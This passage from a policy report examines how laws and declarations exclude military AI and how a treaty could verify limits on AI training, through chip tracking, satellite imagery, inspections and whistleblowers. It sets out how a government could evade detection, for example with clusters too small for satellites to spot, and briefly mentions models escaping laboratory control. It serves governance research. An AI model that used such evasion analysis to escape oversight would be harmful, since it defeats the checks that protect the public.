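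A country also has a general duty not to knowingly let people use its territory to harm other countries. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. If AI agents from a government laboratory attacked foreign hospitals, the victims' government might have a claim. But the rule mostly helps after the damage is done, and the Court can hear a case only if both countries have accepted its authority.

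The most relevant voluntary agreement is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the US State Department launched in February 2023. More than 50 countries support it, though China and Russia do not. Its signatories should be able to detect unintended behaviour in military AI and switch off deployed systems that show it. That amounts to guarding against loss of control, and the declaration covers development as well as use. But nobody checks whether governments comply. At a conference in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a newer declaration on military AI, but the United States and China did not.

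None of the texts in the table warns of extinction.

| Text | Binding? | Loss of control | Military or secret work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | no | yes, as problems of control | not mentioned |
| US-led military declaration, 2023 | no | yes, as unintended behaviour | covered |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | yes | in the preamble | excluded if that is the only purpose |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | on countries that ratify it, once in force | no | defence excluded, national security optional |
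| Biden–Xi understanding, 2024 | no | only over nuclear launch decisions | covers use, not research |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | no | yes, as human control | not mentioned |
| US–China dialogue and channel, September 2026 | no | "incidents" undefined | unclear |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | no | yes, by name | not mentioned |
| Shenzhen promise, November 2026 | no | human involvement in military decisions | covers use, not research |
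| Autonomous weapons mandate, November 2026 | no rules yet | not mentioned | would cover weapons only |

### Why governments keep defence out, and what critics answer

Part of the explanation is legal. The EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member country, and the Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes national defence from the Council's work. The AI Act also states that international law is a better framework for AI that uses lethal force. Politics mattered too. Documents obtained by the journalists' group Investigate Europe show that France pressed for a broad exemption during the negotiations.

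Governments also have practical reasons to avoid disclosure and strict limits. An enemy would learn how to defeat a military model from a report on how it fails. A country that obeyed strict limits could fall behind one that refused them or cheated. Russia has argued in the weapons talks, according to JURIST, that countries must balance humanitarian concerns against their defence interests, and most military powers would probably agree in private.

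Critics object first on legal grounds. In a 2022 opinion for a European civil-society group, the lawyer Douwe Korff argued that EU law did not justify such a sweeping exclusion. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2020 that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But that case was about orders to telephone and internet companies to keep their customers' data, and the judges accepted that the directive did not cover measures a state carries out entirely by itself. The ruling therefore gives critics a better argument about contractors than about government laboratories.

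The laws of war mainly govern how armies fight. They barely cover a model that escapes from a laboratory in peacetime, before any commander has decided to use it. By excluding military AI, the AI Act therefore leaves it to a body of law that mostly doesn't address loss of control. The exclusion also depends on a system's purpose, but a misaligned model would be equally dangerous whether its makers meant it for war or for medicine.

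Secrecy makes inspection difficult, but governments have let outsiders examine secret military work before. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors into military sites. The US Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 after serious safety failures at nuclear weapons plants. Its experts have security clearances, can enter the plants and read classified documents, and publish most of their recommendations. They do not judge whether the country should have the weapons, and the energy secretary can reject their advice. A similar board for military AI could check whether a laboratory had isolated its test machines properly without revealing what the model was for, though the board would answer to the same government as the laboratory.

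## Could a treaty detect a secret state AI programme?

A treaty could probably detect a secret AI programme that needed hundreds of thousands of chips, but it could easily miss one that needed a few hundred. Detection therefore depends on how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and that amount keeps falling. A government could hide forbidden work in a secret data centre, or do it in a known one and lie about what the chips were running.

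### From chips to compute

Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI treaty rely on counting chips and the calculations those chips can do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives several reasons for this. Frontier models need enormous amounts of compute, and the buildings that supply it are easy to spot. Chips are physical objects that a government can withhold, whereas data and code are easy to copy. Very few companies make the best chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of them. Checking a finished model would be harder, because current methods of examining a model's inner workings are too unreliable to prove anything to a rival state.

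A simple formula connects chips to training:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a government runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the government uses only 40% of their capacity. The total is 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8,640,000, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations (FLOP). Nvidia's H100 chip runs at roughly this speed in a common number format, and about twice as fast in a less precise one. Analysts often measure other chips in "H100-equivalents".

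The formula also gives the number of chips a cheat would need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways of checking them. Four of the proposals set upper limits on training, ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the MIRI draft to 10<sup>27</sup>. A government would need about 290 chips like those in the example to reach the lowest limit in 100 days, and about 290,000 to reach the highest. A stricter limit is therefore much harder to enforce.

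A fixed limit also becomes weaker as training methods improve. The table assumes that the chips stay the same and that methods become three times as efficient each year, an estimate cited in the MIRI draft.

| Years from now | Compute needed for an equally good model | Chips needed for 100 days | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10,000 | 10 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 3,300 | 3.3 megawatts |
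| 2 | 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 1,100 | 1.1 megawatts |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 370 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 4 | 4.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 120 | 0.1 megawatts |

A treaty with a fixed limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would forbid this model at first but allow it after two years. After three years, a country training at the limit could produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP when the treaty began. To keep forbidding the same models, the parties would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. Training compute is also an imperfect measure of ability, because some models do better by calculating for longer before they answer, without any new training.

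The first superintelligence might need far more than 10,000 chips, which would make it easier to detect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents by about late 2027. Five years later, at the same rate of improvement, an equally good model would need only about 10,000. If dangerous AI first takes a cluster of around 2.5 million, monitoring large sites could work for several years, and for longer if the treaty also slowed research into better methods.

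### The methods

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the access they require. Countries can use some without the suspect's permission. Others require the suspect to admit inspectors, or require chip makers to build monitoring into their products. The table also covers the main methods in other proposals.

| Method | What it can detect | What it needs from the suspected state | Available in late 2026? |
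|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | missing chips | little, if the countries that make chips cooperate | partly |
| Registered data centres | large training runs missing from the register | a law that makes owners register | no international register |
| Satellite images and power use | large hidden data centres | nothing for images; utility records for precise power data | yes |
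| Devices attached to chips | forbidden work in known data centres | permission to install and protect them | mostly not built or tested |
| Inspections | false declarations and extra chips | entry, sometimes at short notice | the techniques exist, but no AI treaty uses them |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | any violation, including secret research | nothing for spying; legal protection for whistleblowers | yes, but whistleblower protection is patchy |

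New chips are the easiest to follow. Three companies make the specialised memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Monitors at a few factories could record each new chip and follow it to a data centre. Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using public information, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always show where it is.

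Smugglers can get around existing controls on AI chip sales. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the American think tank CNAS, says that large volumes of AI chips are probably being smuggled into China. Customs and bank records could help investigators find these shipments. Wasil and colleagues point to the US government's Blue Lantern programme, which checks the buyers of American weapons before and after delivery, as a model for similar checks on chip buyers.

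Monitors could check their other evidence against a register of data centres. The UN board describes one scheme in which a developer would have to notify its government or an international body before a large training run. The company renting out the chips would confirm this before giving the developer access. The board considers this technically feasible. But a government that owns its chips doesn't need to rent any, so nobody could refuse it access.

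Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group combines satellite images with permits and company disclosures to estimate a site's power and compute. Cooling equipment is the main clue, because a data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. In the sample that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

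The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The cluster in the worked example would therefore be just large enough to spot. A year later, a cluster that could train an equally good model would be too small to spot. Electricity records are also ambiguous, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines use a lot of power day and night too. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, which is far too many to inspect closely.

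These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten say monitors couldn't rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be hard to hide. In 100 days, 100,000 such chips could do about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, enough to train a recent frontier model. The threshold of 10,000 comes from a single public analysis, and spy agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

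Once monitors know about a data centre, they have to find out what its chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do this. Security features inside each chip could log its work. Devices on the cables between chips could record the data they exchange. Or sensors could measure electricity use while a separate, trusted computer repeated some of the declared work. If the repeated work gave the same results and the declared work accounted for all the electricity, little capacity would be left for a secret project.

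A newer proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), would monitor only the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Devices on those cables would compute short codes, called hashes, from all the data passing through. A hash doesn't reveal the data, but it would no longer match if someone changed the data afterwards. Auditors could later ask for the original data, check it against the hashes, and examine it in a facility designed to keep it private.

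None of these devices is ready to police a treaty between rivals. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around them until engineers have done much more research and testing. The UN board reports that some experts think chips with built-in monitoring could be in mass production within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible to make them secure enough for rival states. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, which works on verification hardware,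 would benefit from that support.

Governments could use inspectors while they wait for better verification technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could count chips, read training records and interview engineers. But they can only enter buildings they know about, and a government can delay them or refuse them entry, though a refusal would alert the other parties that something might be wrong.

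People are the best source on a programme too small for satellites to find. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower schemes simple and ready to use, but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Wasil and colleagues cite an American scheme that pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In 2018, three people who exposed misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million, after the bank settled the case for $415 million in 2016. An engineer at a secret military laboratory would risk prison, but regular interviews with staff would give her a safe way to talk to foreign inspectors, which she might otherwise lack.

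Spies can work without the state's consent, and they may be the only way to discover research that uses few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to check limits on research and treats secret projects as a separate category. Using several methods together would help. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of finding a programme, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would find it. In practice the methods wouldn't be fully independent, since a government that is good at keeping its staff quiet is probably also good at hiding its purchases.

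### Nuclear inspection and the biological weapons ban

Nuclear inspectors have shown that rivals can check on each other. The LessWrong post *If you can't trust, then verify* describes how, for two decades, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked an American plant in Utah. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). The centre compared 99 verification arrangements from 33 treaties and expects an AI treaty to need a mixture of them.

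*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, though undiscovered violations would not have been counted. An earlier IAEA system, which concentrated on the sites that governments declared, missed serious violations. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site the agency had visited regularly. The IAEA now asks whether a country's declaration is complete as well as correct. An AI treaty would also have to check completeness, which is much harder than checking correctness.

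Even a good detection system would miss some attempts. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites IAEA assessments that put the chance of detection at about 90%. At that rate, the chance of missing at least one of three independent secret programmes would be about 27%, which is far too high if a single secret superintelligence could kill everyone.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union was able to break it on a huge scale. This is partly because, as *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may contain valuable commercial secrets. Missile silos, by contrast, are large, fixed and easy to recognise. Talks on adding inspections to the convention failed because of disputes over business confidentiality, defensive research and export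 controls.

Daley places frontier AI between missile silos and biotechnology. Training a frontier model is currently more like building missiles, because it needs a large site, a lot of power and chips from a few suppliers. But the same chips can run a commercial service one day and train a military model the next, which is closer to the problem with fermenters. If training comes to need few enough resources to fit in an ordinary building, AI will resemble biology much more closely. A finished model already resembles it in one respect, because it is a file and inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy.

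### The trouble with military secrets

Military secrecy is the hardest obstacle because the evidence that would reassure a rival would also help it in a war. To check that a training run stayed within a limit, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and when they are used. Inspectors could also learn from this how quickly a country can expand its computing power, where its weak points are and which sites do secret work. A treaty that exempted military sites would protect these secrets, but would leave a government free to train a dangerous model there.

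Daley argues that better monitoring technology could make an agreement harder to reach. AI good enough to find a forbidden training run in a mass of data could also find military secrets in it, possibly years later. A government that feared this would hand over less data. Its rival would then be less certain that the government was complying and would demand more access.

He thinks monitoring systems should let the inspected country confirm exactly what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. This has not yet been proven to work against a determined government. The UN board suggests neutral data centres that rival countries would build and guard together, where they could run sensitive checks without giving each other the underlying data. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring could also concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever ran it.

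Governments would still have to decide how much doubt they could accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven. Neither number came from the science, and other disagreements remained. The treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise treat every possible way of cheating as proof that nobody could enforce it.

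### How long could a programme stay hidden?

The most detailed public estimate is of how much a government could hide, not how soon it would be found. It accompanies Plan A, the plan in *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, where the United States and China monitor each other's chips and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the project thinks the two governments could find about 98.5% of existing chips with help from chip makers' customer records. A country that secretly kept the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

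A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the assumptions that China would begin diverting chips a year before the agreement and that the United States would carry out its part competently. Under those assumptions, China could probably keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 150 times as many chips as in the worked example, before allowing for the chance that someone would find them. Project members say they had different intuitions about secret programmes and are still very uncertain.

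The 98.5% figure also looks optimistic. Epoch AI could trace about 78% of frontier chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a million chips, about 5% of the total, would remain untraced. Governments with full access to sales records should do better than researchers using public information.

The claim that cheating would take more than ten years assumes that a hidden project has far less compute than everyone else and can't easily make up the difference with better methods. Plan A would therefore limit research into more efficient AI. One critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* thinks researchers will probably discover a much more efficient method anyway, one that might run on modest hardware. Another participant points out that if both governments knew of such a method, each could secretly use it. Astral Codex Ten accepts that such agreements would become impossible once university-scale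 computers could train a dangerous AI.

How soon monitors would need to find a secret programme depends on how quickly it could succeed. Suppose they had a 20% chance of finding it each year. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody has experience of looking for such programmes. Monitors would then have about an even chance of finding it within three years. A programme that needed ten years would have an 89% chance of being found first, but one that needed only two would have a 64% chance of staying hidden long enough.

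### Could partial verification slow a race?

A treaty could discourage cheating even if monitors might miss it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the expected gain. If the chance of detection is 30% and the penalty is 100 units, a country shouldn't cheat for a gain of less than 30 units. A secret programme also has to escape every method of detection for as long as it lasts, because a single detection would expose it.

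But a government that expected superintelligence to make it the world's dominant power might consider the gain worth any penalty. It might also expect to be too powerful to punish by the time anyone found out. Partial verification would work better between governments that think they would probably lose control of a superintelligence, because they would see less to gain from building one first.

Verification can also change what each side expects of the other. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, the United States needs only modest confidence that China will hold back, and fairly weak monitoring might provide it. If both sides valued mutual restraint less, monitoring would have to be much better.

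A more modest agreement might require countries only to declare large training runs and let others monitor them. Daley thinks this could appeal to the United States and China if neither expected a small lead to last, because each could continue its research with less fear of a surprise. A country that expected a lasting advantage would have little reason to join. Armstrong and colleagues' race model suggests that the agreement could also backfire if governments saw each other's progress but not each other's safety measures.

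Monitoring couldn't stop a country from breaking an agreement openly. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has criticised Plan A for letting countries build up large numbers of chips that they could quickly turn to forbidden research if the agreement collapsed. A treaty that limited the number of chips would leave a country with fewer to redirect.

Monitors also have to detect a forbidden training run early. If they discover it only after the model is finished and copied, Daley writes, they have "information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance, such as extra inspections or suspended market access. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the system for checking the 1996 nuclear test ban. Daley thinks AI researchers and governments need to work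 much faster, and could begin with short national or unofficial exercises before anyone negotiates a treaty.
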